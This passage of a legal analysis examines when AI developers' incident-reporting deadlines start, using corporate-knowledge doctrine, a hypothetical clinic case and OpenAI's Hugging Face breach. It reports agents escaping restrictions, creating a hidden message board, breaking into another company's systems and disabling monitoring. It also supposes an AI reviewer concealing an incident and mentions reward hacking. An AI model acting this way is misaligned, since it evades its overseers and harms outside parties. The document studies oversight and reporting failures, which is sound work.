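In few cases does a company openly argue that the news never reached the right person, probably because these clauses make the argument unlikely to succeed. The fullest example is the Twitter decision, where the company blamed its late notice on a failure to tell its data protection officer. That case arose under a law without a deeming provision.

Presence Health, a hospital group in Illinois, gave a similar explanation under a law that has such a provision. On 22 October 2013 it discovered that paper operating-room schedules with details of 836 patients were missing. It told the health department on 31 January 2014, 101 days later, and blamed miscommunication between members of its workforce. Because the rule counts any workforce member's knowledge, Presence was effectively admitting that the clock had already started. It paid $475,000 in 2017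 to settle, so no court ruled on the question.

Roche's case involved far more reports. In 2012 British inspectors found about 80,000 reports, collected through a patient-support programme in the United States, that the company hadn't assessed as possible side effects of its drugs. They included 15,161 deaths, though many of those patients were seriously ill and the drugs may not have caused their deaths. Roche said the failure was unintentional, and EMA's later review found no change in the drugs' balance of benefits and risks. People working for the programme had received the information, but the staff who evaluated drug safety had not. Because this can happen, European rules start the clock when people like the programme's workers receive the information.

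A deeming provision can set the date the clock starts without ensuring that staff pass the news on. Hospitals have their own deadline of ten working days, which starts when medical personnel learn of the event. In December 2015 the FDA inspected 17 hospitals after reports of infections and cancers linked to medical devices. It found that several had not filed required reports and that staff were often unaware of the reporting rules or untrained in them.

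Even compliance professionals can misread such a clause. *Medical Device Reporting in Ambulatory Care*, from the patient-safety organisation ECRI, discusses whether a facility's clock starts when a doctor or nurse knows, when the risk manager hears, or when staff decide that the device contributed. It treats the date the reporting manager receives an internal report as one a facility might choose. But the FDA's definition of medical personnel includes licensed clinicians as well as employees who receive adverse-event reports, so a nurse's knowledge starts the clock even if the manager hears later.

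Three of the regimes make late internal reporting easier to spot by requiring companies to say when they learned of the problem. A health-data notice must give the date of discovery, if known, and a nuclear report must give the date on which the company obtained the information. A full consumer-product report must include a chronological account that begins with the first information that led to the report. For the clinic's developer, that account would start with the engineer's odd log entries on 3 March. Neither SB 53 nor the EU Code of Practice requires a comparable date.

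### What the AI laws contain instead

None of the AI laws has a comparable clause. SB 53's reporting duty refers only to the developer. Its whistleblower provisions protect employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That group is much like the employees "capable of appreciating the significance" of a hazard under the consumer-product rule. The whistleblower provisions don't address who can start a deadline, though a court might take them as a hint about whose knowledge should matter.

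SB 53 also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel for these employees and to share their disclosures with officers and directors at least once a quarter. That quarterly schedule governs how information moves within the company, and it can't be read as extra time to report an incident. A quarter is about six times the 15-day reporting period, so a developer could meet the schedule and still file months late.

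The reporting triggers in New York's RAISE Act and the FRONTIER bill also refer to the developer without identifying anyone inside it. The EU Code calls for signatories to assign responsibility for managing serious incidents. This resembles the consumer-product rule's responsible official, but the Code does not link the date a signatory becomes aware to that official's knowledge or anyone else's.

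The AI laws are closer to the older regimes on how much a company must know. New York's reasonable-belief trigger is similar to the device rule's, which is information that "reasonably suggests" a reportable event. The EU Code also doesn't require proof of the cause to start the clock.

The FDA, the Consumer Product Safety Commission and the ASX created their deeming provisions through regulations, interpretations or listing rules, not legislation. The main exception is the health-data clause, since Congress wrote a version of it into the statute. This history weakens an argument a developer could make, that legislators know how to write a deeming provision and chose not to write one for AI incidents, so only senior people's knowledge should count. New York's new office could make a similar rule for AI incidents, and the European Commission could address the question in guidance, but California's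 Office of Emergency Services has much less room to act.

Adding "any employee" to SB 53 or the RAISE Act wouldn't by itself settle the deadline in the clinic case. Device and drug companies report suspected harm, which one person can usually recognise from one complaint. If the clinic's complaint didn't reveal the loss of control, no single employee knew about both the loss of control and the injury before 12 March. A clause modelled on the health-data rule would probably start the clock on 9 or 10 March, because it would count what the support agent could have learned by asking.

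## Whether alerts, logs and AI reviewers can give a company knowledge

The rules on medical devices, drugs and patient records all start the reporting period based on what a person knows. An AI developer often gets its first information about an incident from machines. Monitoring software scans what its AI agents do, servers store logs that nobody reads, and a second AI model may review alerts before any employee sees them. The doctrines of corporate knowledge come from disputes about what people knew, and the AI reporting laws don't explain how to apply those doctrines when only a machine has recorded the facts.

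In the clinic example, the alert of 5 March concerned only the agent's misbehaviour. To isolate the question of whether an alert can give a company knowledge, suppose instead that it described the whole incident, in which the agent left its permitted systems, stopped an infusion pump at the clinic, and copied a nurse's message about the patient's resulting injury. Anyone who read this alert would know enough to report.

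### Information and knowledge

In *Functional Corporate Knowledge*, Diamantis (2019) imagines handing someone $1.61, $2.37 and $0.96 and asking whether they have at least five dollars. Most people don't know until they add the amounts and get $4.94, although they had all the information from the start. A developer with billions of entries in its log archive has the same problem.

Diamantis, an American law professor, argues that current doctrine fails to draw this distinction. Under ordinary imputation, a company knows something only if one employee knows everything relevant, so it can hold the figures indefinitely without knowing the total. The collective knowledge doctrine has the opposite fault, because it sets no limit on the inferences a court may treat the company as having drawn. Machine logs make both faults worse. Nobody has read most of the entries, so under ordinary imputation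 the developer does not know what they contain. A court that extended collective knowledge to logs would treat the developer as knowing nearly everything its models had ever done.

### Software as a tool

Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a computer program can't be an agent. The *Restatement* describes programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them" (quoted in Powell, *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*). A legal agent must be a person, able to hold rights and owe duties. A software monitor owes its developer no duty to pass on information, so it has no knowledge that the law could impute to the developer.

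The *Restatement* dates from 2006 and limits this statement to programs as they are "at present". Powell thinks its drafters had simple automated programs in mind and that the law should now recognise autonomous systems as persons. Desai and Riedl (2026) disagree in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*. They regard AI agents as fundamentally software and would use agency law to specify the harms that engineers should prevent. A court that only had to decide when a report was due would probably follow the *Restatement*, since making software a legal person is a very large step for settling a deadline.

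Under the tool view, a developer is still responsible for what its staff can infer from their tools. An on-call engineer who sees a banner reading "critical: possible injury" has reason to know that something serious may have happened, even without clicking on it. If nobody sees the banner, the tool view holds that it gives the developer no knowledge.

### Treating the company as knowing what its software registers

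Diamantis objects that companies will escape liability as software replaces staff. In *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020), he borrows a philosophical theory that a mind includes outside aids, such as a calculator or a card index, if they do enough of its work. He argues on this basis that the law must sometimes treat companies as "knowing" information stored on their servers.

*The Problem of Algorithmic Corporate Misconduct* (2019), Diamantis's summary of the argument on Oxford Law Blogs, says that a company that uses an algorithm in an employee's role should have the same mental state as a company that behaves the same way through employees. The argument doesn't depend on software having a mind. *Employed Algorithms* (Diamantis 2022) applies a similar rule to any algorithm that a company substantially controls and substantially benefits from. A developer's own monitoring software easily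 meets both conditions.

The 2019 article proposes a two-factor test for when a company has knowledge. The first factor is effort, which CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Toward More Efficient Corporate Knowledge* describes as the cost of a system that would put one employee with enough authority in a position to know. The second is obviousness, or how far similar companies gather and process the same information. A court should be more willing to find knowledge when the effort is lower and the obviousness greater. Reading an alert that a monitor has already produced takes little effort, but finding one odd log entry among billions may take a great deal if no one yet knows what to look for.

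Diamantis designed this test to decide whether a company knew something, mainly in criminal cases, but a reporting deadline depends on when it knew. A court could start the clock on the day a cheap, ordinary system would have informed the right employee. That is very close to the rule in *Fox v. Ethicon Endo-Surgery*, so a California judge might reach the same date without any theory of corporate minds.

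According to the law firm Jones Walker, the scholars Gervais and Nay make the related point that courts already attribute intent to companies, which have no minds. That answers the objection that only a mind can know something. But courts normally attribute to a company the knowledge and intent of its people, and if nobody has opened the alert, nobody has knowledge of it to attribute.

Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, tries to measure corporate knowledge. The score for a fact depends on how quickly and how reliably the company's best available procedure could establish it:

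score = 1 / (1 + *t*/*τ*) × (1 − *e*)

Here *t* is the time the procedure is expected to take, *τ* is a reference time that suits the context, and *e* is the procedure's total error rate. With a reference time of one hour, a 15-minute check with a 10% error rate scores 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. If the company runs the procedure and the score passes a threshold set for the relevant legal standard, the company has actual knowledge. If it could have run the procedure but didn't, it has constructive knowledge.

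The formula scores slow investigations too low, even when they are accurate. With the same reference time, a 30-hour investigation with a 1% error rate scores about 0.03, so a developer that had just established the truth with near certainty would count as not knowing it. A court could choose a longer reference time, but once a company has the answer, the time it took to find it shouldn't matter. Perrier's distinction between checks a company ran and checks it neglected is more useful than the score.

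### Records that someone had reason to consult

In German law, the 1996 judgment on how organisations must arrange their knowledge also covers their files. An organisation must keep information that staff could recognise as likely to matter later. It counts as knowing what is in the file if it had a particular reason to look and could reasonably have been expected to do so.

The German test dates a company's knowledge from the day it had reason to check its records. It also prevents a company from being treated as knowing everything in its archive. But the test comes mainly from disputes between parties to a contract. A limitation period that starts with knowledge is more like a reporting deadline, and in those cases German courts usually ask what the staff responsible for the claim knew, which is better for the developer.

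### Quoine and the programmer's knowledge

*Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), from the Singapore Court of Appeal, is the best-known judgment on what a company knows when its software acts alone. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it using software that Maxime Boonen had designed. The software offered to sell ether at ten bitcoin each if the exchange's list of orders was nearly empty. On 19 April 2017 a fault at Quoine emptied the list. The exchange's software then closed out the positions of customers who had traded with borrowed money and bought ether on their behalf at B2C2's price, roughly 250 times the market rate.

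Quoine reversed the trades and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the contracts were void because B2C2 knew, or should have known, that the buyers were making a mistake. But nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades until after they had happened. The court looked at what the programmer, Boonen, had known, because B2C2's software was deterministic, meaning the same input always produced the same output. Boonen hadn't foreseen such a chain of events or set the price to exploit one, so B2C2 won.

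The court also counted anything that the programmer, or whoever was running the software, learned between the programming and the trade. Otherwise, someone could notice a mistake and leave the program running to profit from it. Boonen's email the next morning about a "major Quoine database breakdown" came too late to count.

Four of the five judges were in the majority (Fountain Court, *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal*, 2020). The fifth, Lord Mance, dissented and would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would think on learning of the trades.

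*Quoine* supports the tool view, because the court looked for the company's knowledge in the people behind the software, not in the software itself. The case is much less useful for deciding when a duty to report begins. The majority's reasoning covers deterministic programs, whereas an AI model can respond differently to the same alert, and its engineers didn't write out its rules. The programmer's knowledge also predates the incident, since an engineer who built a monitor in January couldn't have known then about an injury on 1 March. And while the court accepted that knowing about a *type* of mistake could be enough, a developer has to report a particular incident.

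### An alert that nobody opened

Suppose the full alert arrives on Friday 5 March and nobody opens it until 12 March. If the reporting period starts on delivery, the California report is due on 20 March and the New York report on 8 March. If it starts when someone opens the alert, the California report is due on 27 March and the New York report on 15 March.

Perrier's approach leads to the earlier dates. In one of Perrier's examples, a medical-device maker's validated monitoring software finds a failure rate of 0.1%, twice the safe limit. The company has actual knowledge of a possible defect as soon as the software returns the result, even if nobody has read it, and must investigate and report. Diamantis's test would probably also favour an early date if other developers read their alerts promptly.

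The tool view puts the date at 12 March. The Supreme Court's decision in *Intel v. Sulyma* supports this view because it distinguishes receiving a document from being aware of its contents. The number of alerts also matters, because if a monitor sends 5,000 a day and nearly all are false, a true one is almost as hard to notice as an entry in a log.

Section 1-202 of the Uniform Commercial Code, which both California and New York have enacted, offers a compromise. Under it, an organisation is treated as having information from the time the person handling the transaction would have received it if the organisation had used due diligence. Due diligence means having reasonable routines for passing on significant information and following them. A developer with such routines would probably have opened a critical alert by Monday 8 March, so the California report would be due on 23 March and the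 New York report on 11 March. The section governs commercial transactions, so a judge could apply it to incident reports only by analogy.

In California, 12 March remains the most likely starting date, because nobody discovers anything before then. New York's phrase "learning facts" also seems to require a person to learn them, though a court might be less lenient toward a developer whose own system had marked the facts as critical. European regulators would probably choose 8 March or earlier, since under their data-protection guidance a company can't benefit from neglecting a warning.

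### An alert closed by an AI reviewer

Now suppose that an AI model reviews the alert on 5 March, writes an accurate two-line summary that mentions the injury, and closes the alert as a duplicate. If an on-call employee had done this, New York law would treat the developer as knowing about the incident that day, and California law probably would too. The argument for treating the model's review like an employee's is strongest in this case, because the model was doing an employee's job and left a written record of the facts. Under the *Restatement*, however, the developer does not know about the incident until a person reads the summary.

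Parity with human staff is much less useful if the model misread the alert and summarised it as routine maintenance. If an employee made that mistake, the company would be treated as knowing only what a sensible reviewer should have inferred from the alert. It isn't clear who counts as a sensible reviewer when the reviewer is a model. A model may catch patterns that no human would notice and miss something obvious to trained staff, so comparing it with them could be too lenient on some alerts and too harsh on others.

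*Quoine* suggests looking at the people who run the AI reviewer. If an audit in February had shown that it wrongly closed one serious alert in twenty, and managers left it running without human checks, they would have known that it was missing incidents. The Singapore court treats shutting one's eyes to the obvious as actual knowledge. But the managers didn't know or suspect that the model had missed this particular incident, so the reporting period probably wouldn't begin under the American test for wilful blindness. The audit would be better evidence that a large developer had failed to follow its safety framework.

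An AI reviewer might also close an alert to protect the agent, particularly if both run on the same underlying model. The law doesn't impute an employee's knowledge to the company when the employee acts against it, so if AI reviewers were treated like employees, the reviewer's knowledge presumably wouldn't be imputed either. The concealment could itself be reportable under the deception provision if it showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. The reporting period for the concealment would start when a person found out about it.

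### A 60% chance of a serious event

Suppose the monitor gives only a 60% chance that the agent's session involved a serious event, without describing the incident. Perrier warns that the law shouldn't credit such a score until someone has calibrated it by checking it against results. If a monitor is calibrated, about 60% of the sessions it scores at 60% involve a serious event. If the developer had reviewed 200 earlier alerts with this score and found 12 real events, the true chance would be about 6%, which is hardly grounds for a reasonable belief.

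Even a calibrated 60% probability wouldn't amount to discovery in California, because there would still be a 40% chance that no serious event had happened. New York's reasonable-belief trigger is easier to meet, and if a court borrowed the probable-cause standard, 60% would be more than enough. But the monitor's definition of a "serious event" may not match the statute's. If only half of the real events injure anyone, the chance of a reportable incident falls to 30%.

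In Europe, a 60% probability that harm occurred falls short of a reasonable degree of certainty. If the developer already knows about the harm from another source, a 60% probability might be enough to show a reasonable likelihood that the model caused it.

In practice, a score like this is mainly a reason to open the logs, which may take only minutes. Most regulators would care more about how soon the developer checked the logs than about the exact percentage. New York's trigger doesn't apply to a developer that never checks them, unless the 60% score already supports a reasonable belief that an incident occurred.

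### An old incident found in stored logs

A developer may find an incident months later by searching its logs again, as Anthropic did with its model's false tip to the police. Suppose the clinic never complains and no alert goes off. A server logs the agent's actions on 2 March. On 3 August the developer learns that the same version of the agent has broken into another hospital. It doesn't search its old logs until 14 September, and it calls the clinic two days later.

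| Date | What happens | Basis for starting California's clock | Report due |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 March | The agent injures the patient | None, since SB 53 counts from discovery | No deadline yet |
| 2 March | The server writes the log | Stored information counts as known | 17 March |
| 3 August | The second break-in gives a reason to search | The German test, allowing two days to search and call the clinic | 20 August |
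| 14 September | The search reveals the agent's actions | None on the factual reading, since nobody knows about the injury | No deadline yet |
| 16 September | The clinic confirms the injury | Factual reading | 1 October |

The date of the log is the hardest start date for the duty to defend. It would put the developer in breach before anyone had a reason to look, and even Diamantis wouldn't treat everything on a server as known to the company.

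Perrier argues that a board has a weaker excuse for not knowing a fact if it could have found it in milliseconds than if archivists would have needed months. But under this theory, if the developer installed a fast and accurate search tool on 1 June, it could count from that day as having constructive knowledge of every incident in its archive, and all the reporting periods would start at once. The German requirement of a particular reason to search avoids this problem, which makes 3 August a better starting date than 1 June.

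Under the factual reading, the reporting period starts on 16 September, which is still the most likely answer in California. New York's 72 hours would also start that day and end on 19 September. The EU Code's five-day period for cybersecurity breaches could start with the search itself, which would make that report due on 19 September too. The developer's six-week wait in August and September does not change any of these dates, although a court could consider it when setting a penalty.

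### Notices from outsiders

A notice from outside the company differs from a log because someone has already understood the problem and described it. It is hard to decide whether the reporting period starts when the notice arrives, when someone reads it, or when the company has checked it.

Suppose the clinic sends its complaint through the developer's support chatbot on 9 March, and no employee reads it until 12 March. Under California's version of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a message counts as received once it enters the system the recipient has designated, "even if no individual is aware of its receipt". In *Quoine*, the Singapore Court of Appeal relied on a similar 2007 English decision that held insurers to policies their software had issued without their knowledge.

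Both rules concern business transactions and determine when a message takes effect, not when the recipient knows its contents. They still make it harder for a developer to direct all complaints to a chatbot and then argue that nobody told the company anything. A careful company would arrange for reports of injury to reach a person within a day or so.

The sender shouldn't have to find the right department either. Spitzer (2008) discusses an Austrian Supreme Court decision against an insurer that knew about an accident but disputed whether the news had reached the right department. The court held that the insurer should have told that department itself, and cited a consumer law that stops companies from insisting on delivery to a particular office. An injured patient is closer to a consumer than the clinic is, but the point about passing on the news applies to both.

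The date of delivery deserves more weight when a report comes from an outside evaluator, because the developer asked for the work, chose who would receive the report, and should expect bad news in it. If the evaluator only advises the developer, what the evaluator knows probably doesn't count as the developer's knowledge in California until the report is delivered. It seems reasonable for the developer to then take a day or two to read a long report, but not three weeks. A warning given on a call counts when the employee hears it, even if the written report comes later.

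Bug hunters send many reports that turn out to be wrong, so a company needs some time to check them. European data-protection guidance allows a short check unless the report contains clear proof. In the *Twitter* case, the regulator counted the reporting period from about a week after the researcher's report, and that week included the holidays.

Most bug reports describe a flaw rather than harm that has already occurred. A report showing only that an agent can escape its controls doesn't inform the developer of a critical safety incident, so no US reporting period begins. If the report shows that someone has already used the flaw to steal model weights, the EU Code's five-day reporting period may begin. A sender who wants to establish when the developer learned of the problem can ask a named employee to reply, since an automatic acknowledgement proves only that the message arrived.

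## How safety warnings travel inside an AI developer

After someone reads an alert or a support worker receives a complaint, the warning still has to reach a person with the authority to act on it. Under imputation, the law may immediately treat the first reader's knowledge as the company's. But the company usually responds only once the warning reaches someone with authority, so a delay in passing it on can use up the whole reporting period.

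OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face breach is probably the fullest public record of how warnings moved through a frontier developer. OpenAI staff noticed parts of the problem in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July, all before the breach. Nobody connected these observations until an investigation that began on 19 July.

### The usual path

Most technology companies handle warnings in roughly the same way. A monitor raises an alert, or an engineer posts a message about something odd. The engineer on call triages the warning. If the problem looks real, that engineer rates its severity, usually as a number on a short scale, which determines how fast people must respond and who hears about it. A high rating brings in an incident lead, who coordinates the work and can call on other teams. If the event may have legal consequences, the incident lead contacts the company's lawyers, and together they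 brief the executives.

The severity rating matters a lot for a reporting deadline because it often determines whether a lawyer hears of the event. On-call engineers tend to rate problems by visible damage, such as a service outage. If an agent gets around a restriction without breaking anything, the incident will probably get a low rating, even if a reporting law covers it.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the company's official process for handling safety warnings. A warning may come from automated monitoring, an employee, a user's support ticket, a regulator or the press. Staff then follow an internal AI Safety Incident Response Plan to decide whether the event is a safety incident, how severe it is and which teams to notify. Response teams investigate its cause, scope and impact. OpenAI also checks whether any law requires a report and, if so, gathers the information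 for the authorities.

OpenAI treats support tickets as a way of detecting incidents, so it would struggle to argue that a support worker's job didn't include passing on a complaint like the clinic's. The framework also describes the legal analysis last. A developer that worked through the steps in that order could easily use up New York's 72 hours before anyone asked whether a report was due, though the framework doesn't require the lawyers to wait for the investigation to end.

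A warning may also have to reach more than one company. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with SB 53, while OpenAI Ireland Limited is the legal provider of OpenAI's most capable models in the European Union. A warning from an engineer in California therefore has to reach the Irish company too, and Twitter's warning was not passed on properly at that step.

### Where warnings stop

Some warnings never reach incident responders, even though nobody hides them, because researchers treat them as curiosities. People who train models see strange behaviour all the time, especially reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to earn a good score. When an agent gets around a block to look up an answer, a researcher sees a spoiled experiment, so they naturally fix the task, discard the result and perhaps save the example for a paper.

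Other warnings get split between teams. A security team looks for intruders, stolen passwords and damaged systems, while an alignment team studies whether models do what their developers intend. An agent that breaks into a server concerns both. But the security team may repair the server and close the case without asking why the agent attacked it, and the alignment team may never hear about the incident. OpenAI has one response plan for AI safety incidents and another for cybersecurity incidents. In its technical report on the breach, published on 26 August 2026, OpenAI accepted that agents' behaviour doesn't always fit the traditional categories of either.

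A warning can also stay with someone who has no authority to declare an incident. An on-call engineer can usually restart a server or silence an alert, but may not be able to halt another team's expensive experiment, and almost certainly can't decide that a statute applies. The engineer can tell a manager, who may also lack that authority. If nobody knows whose decision it is, each of them can reasonably assume someone else is dealing with it.

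Some warnings are never sent. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, describes an example that California's attorney general used against the company. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

### The internal channel that SB 53 requires

Warnings can also bypass on-call staff and managers through the anonymous channel that SB 53 requires large developers to run for their safety staff. An employee who uses it must believe in good faith that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the act. The developer must send the employee a monthly update on its investigation. It must also report disclosures and its responses to its officers and directors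 every quarter, but it needn't share a disclosure with an officer or director whom the employee accuses of wrongdoing.

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) invites a wider range of concerns. Dated 12 January, less than two weeks after SB 53 took effect, it asks staff to speak up about anything that "feels off", including possible breaches of company policy and serious risks to health or safety. Staff can raise concerns anonymously, and OpenAI forbids retaliation for doing so. The policy also encourages them to use the usual path, ordinary conversation, whenever they can.

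A channel like this helps when an employee is worried and a manager won't listen. It helps much less when nobody recognises a warning, because a researcher who finds an agent's trick merely interesting has no concern to raise. It can also be slow. If an OpenAI employee had used the channel on 26 May, the company could have waited until late August, about six weeks after the breach, to tell its directors and still met the quarterly schedule.

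For a reporting deadline, the channel may be most useful as evidence of when the developer knew about an incident. Disclosures and monthly updates are dated, and once directors have read a disclosure, the developer can't argue that only junior staff knew.

### What OpenAI's staff noticed, and when

In May 2026 OpenAI was training several research models that it didn't intend to release. It had denied internet access to many of the agents running on these models and hadn't given them a way to communicate with each other. The agents found ways to reach the internet and exchange messages by misusing an internal software service, which they turned into a message board.

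By 26 May, agents had used the service to reach the internet. OpenAI says that around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and saw instances of disallowed internet access. OpenAI hasn't identified the team or said whom, if anyone, the team told.

OpenAI attributes the observation only to "an internal team", but The Next Web wrote that OpenAI "knew in late May" what its models were doing. That wording treats the team's knowledge as the company's, which is an everyday form of imputation.

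On 27 June, a cybersecurity monitor flagged suspicious activity inside the research network. Responders traced it to agents taking a test of hacking ability, and found that the agents were using the internal service as a message board and to reach other parts of the network. The test continued. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on-call staff determined it didn't need to stop. OpenAI's word is "advised", which leaves open whether somebody else made the decision.

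The agents used the internal service so heavily that it failed late on 4 July. An alert followed on 5 July, and this time responders found signs that an intruder had gained administrator-level control of the service. They opened a security incident, took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. On 6 July OpenAI told the software's maker about the flaw the agents had used, and on 7 July it resumed the hacking tests.

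As a security response, this was quick and fairly thorough. But OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for it didn't know about the message board or understand why the agents' communication mattered. The on-call responders had identified the message board eight days earlier, and the unnamed team had seen it in May. Rebuilding the service happened to erase the board, but by 8 July the agents had created another and were back on the internet.

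Between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke into Hugging Face and took data from its systems. OpenAI's account doesn't mention anyone at the company noticing at the time. OpenAI had software that reads models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but wasn't running it on these tests. It later estimated that an improved version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

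On 16 July, Hugging Face announced a breach. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attacker had affected OpenAI's data.

On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about unusual activity connected with the same internal service. Responders linked the activity to the hacking tests but had no reason at that point to link it to Hugging Face.

On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside OpenAI, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that Hugging Face had already cancelled credentials from that set, because it had found them in its own investigation of the breach. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI announced its responsibility on 21 July.

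For several days, Hugging Face had known about the break-in and had a server name that pointed to OpenAI, while OpenAI had the agents and their logs. No rule about collective knowledge would combine what two separate companies know, so when a developer's duty to report begins can depend on how soon the victim contacts it.

Almost everything known about the earliest warning comes from OpenAI. METR and Redwood Research (2026) had three investigators at the company for a total of six days, and their review did not cover the earlier incidents in training.

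### A 72-hour clock applied to each date

Suppose a law had required OpenAI to report any loss of control within 72 hours, whether or not it hurt anyone. In fact, California officials decided that SB 53 didn't require a report, and the reporting duties in New York and Illinois hadn't taken effect.

| Clock starts | What OpenAI's staff knew | Report due | Compared with the start of the breach on 11 July |
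| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 26 May (approximate) | A team had seen disallowed internet access and use of the message board | 29 May | 43 days before |
| 27 June | Responders had traced an alert to agents moving around the research network | 30 June | 11 days before |
| 5 July | Responders had found an administrator-level compromise of an internal service | 8 July | 3 days before |
| 11 July | Nothing about the breach, so only a clock that runs from the event would start | 14 July | 3 days after |
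| 16 July | Hugging Face had announced a breach, with no known link to OpenAI | 19 July | 8 days after |
| 19 July | A new alert had exposed further misbehaviour in the hacking tests | 22 July | 11 days after |
| 20 July | Responders had linked OpenAI's agents to the breach | 23 July | 12 days after |
| 21 July | OpenAI had announced its responsibility | 24 July | 13 days after |

The choice of date matters far more here than in the clinic example, where the candidate dates are only days apart. If the clock started on 19 July or later, OpenAI made its public announcement before the report was due, but if it started on 27 June, the report was three weeks overdue by then.

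The May date depends on what "loss of control" means. An agent that reaches the internet against its developer's instructions is out of control in one sense, but the team might reasonably have thought it had found a badly configured block. If every such event were reportable, developers would file a great many reports.

The case for 27 June is stronger, because responders had investigated and knew that agents were cooperating and moving around the network. They thought the test could continue, but that wouldn't prevent a reasonable-belief clock from starting, because such a clock depends on the facts they had. OpenAI's best reply is that this was a hacking test, in which agents probing a network look much like agents doing their job. As far as the responders knew, the activity was also confined to OpenAI's own research environment.

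By 5 July that reply is weaker. The responders had found that an intruder controlled one of the company's own systems, and they revoked the agents' credentials, so they evidently suspected the agents. If the law covered loss of control inside a developer's own network, 5 July looks like the latest defensible date, and 27 June is quite likely the right one. A law that applied only when agents reached outside systems would be harder to apply. The team in May had seen internet access and the responders in July had seen the compromise, so the earlier date would again depend on combining what different employees knew.

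A report on 30 June might not have prevented the breach. The authority would have had 11 days to understand it and respond, and California's Office of Emergency Services has no power to stop a test. The report would more likely have helped inside OpenAI. Somebody fairly senior would have had to approve it, and might have asked whether the agents could still reach the internet. On 5 July, the leaders of the response would also have had a document describing the message board.

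On the same day, OpenAI published a technical report and a summary for general readers, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). It wrote in the report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in the summary that they "should" have. The summary's wording is closer to an admission of fault, but both documents refer to "the benefit of hindsight", and OpenAI does not concede in either that it understood at the time what it had lost control of.

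### California's lawsuit

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that in the weeks before the breach, OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped their testing environment and were misusing other companies' resources. It also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its internal policies, and that the breach was foreseeable because the company used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous.

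Whether a company "ignored" or "missed" a warning sign could decide a case under a reporting law triggered by knowledge. If the company ignored the sign, it knew about it and its duty to report may have begun, whereas a company that missed the sign may have known nothing. Bonta doesn't have to choose between the two accusations, because the complaint's caption cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance statute. Under those laws, it can be enough that a company endangered or misled the public, regardless of when it learned of a particular incident.

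The caption doesn't cite SB 53. Because the Unfair Competition Law covers violations of other statutes, a late report under SB 53 could in principle support a claim like this one. That would be difficult here, given the state's own testimony that the breach didn't meet SB 53's threshold.

Bonta also disputes OpenAI's account of when it learned of its loss of control. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims that it learned of this only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. But according to OpenAI's technical report, its own alert on 19 July started the investigation, and Hugging Face supplied information that confirmed the link the next day. The two sides may partly be talking about different things, since OpenAI had evidence of trouble inside its own network on 5 July but had evidence of the attack on Hugging Face only on 20 July.

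OpenAI allegedly admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If the hypothetical 72-hour law used the same meaning of "lost control", OpenAI would have owed more than 80 reports. So many incidents are a reason to think the reports would be valuable, but also to expect that a regulator would have trouble reading them all within days.

Bonta accuses OpenAI of obstructing the state's investigation by answering subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports that the state wants a court order against the practices, repayment of money that people lost, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The total penalties would depend on how the court counted violations.

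OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" since the breach, including publishing technical and independent reports and strengthening its safeguards. Pusateri also promised that OpenAI would keep cooperating with Bonta's office.

This reply covers what OpenAI did after 20 July, but the harder allegations concern the eight weeks before that. The lawsuit could eventually uncover the missing evidence, such as what the team wrote down in May and who saw it. Fifteen states had already demanded that OpenAI preserve evidence about the breach, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

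### OpenAI's new escalation protocol

After the breach OpenAI began adding a protocol for misbehaving models to its incident response plan. The protocol has four parts:

- Severity levels will determine which behaviours staff must escalate. The behaviours include attempts to get around boundaries, unauthorised coordination between agents, and circumvention of another company's security.
- Automated alerts and employees' own observations will both go through triage and escalation.
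- The plan will specify which security, safety and other teams must take part in a response.
- OpenAI will clarify who can decide to pause an activity, isolate a system, notify affected outsiders or allow work to resume.

OpenAI has also connected its monitoring of models' written reasoning to a system meant to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the people paged can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

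This would probably have changed the outcome on 27 June if the alert had received the highest rating. The responders had found that the activity was real, so they couldn't have called it a false positive and would have had to pause the test. The list of behaviours would also have helped the team in May, because they wouldn't have had to judge whether unauthorised communication between agents was interesting or dangerous. On 5 July the alignment staff should have been part of the response.

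But the pause depends on a person or program rating the severity correctly, and the reasoning monitors don't work if an agent disables them. In August OpenAI was still developing much of the system, including a way to shut tests down automatically when nobody answers a page.

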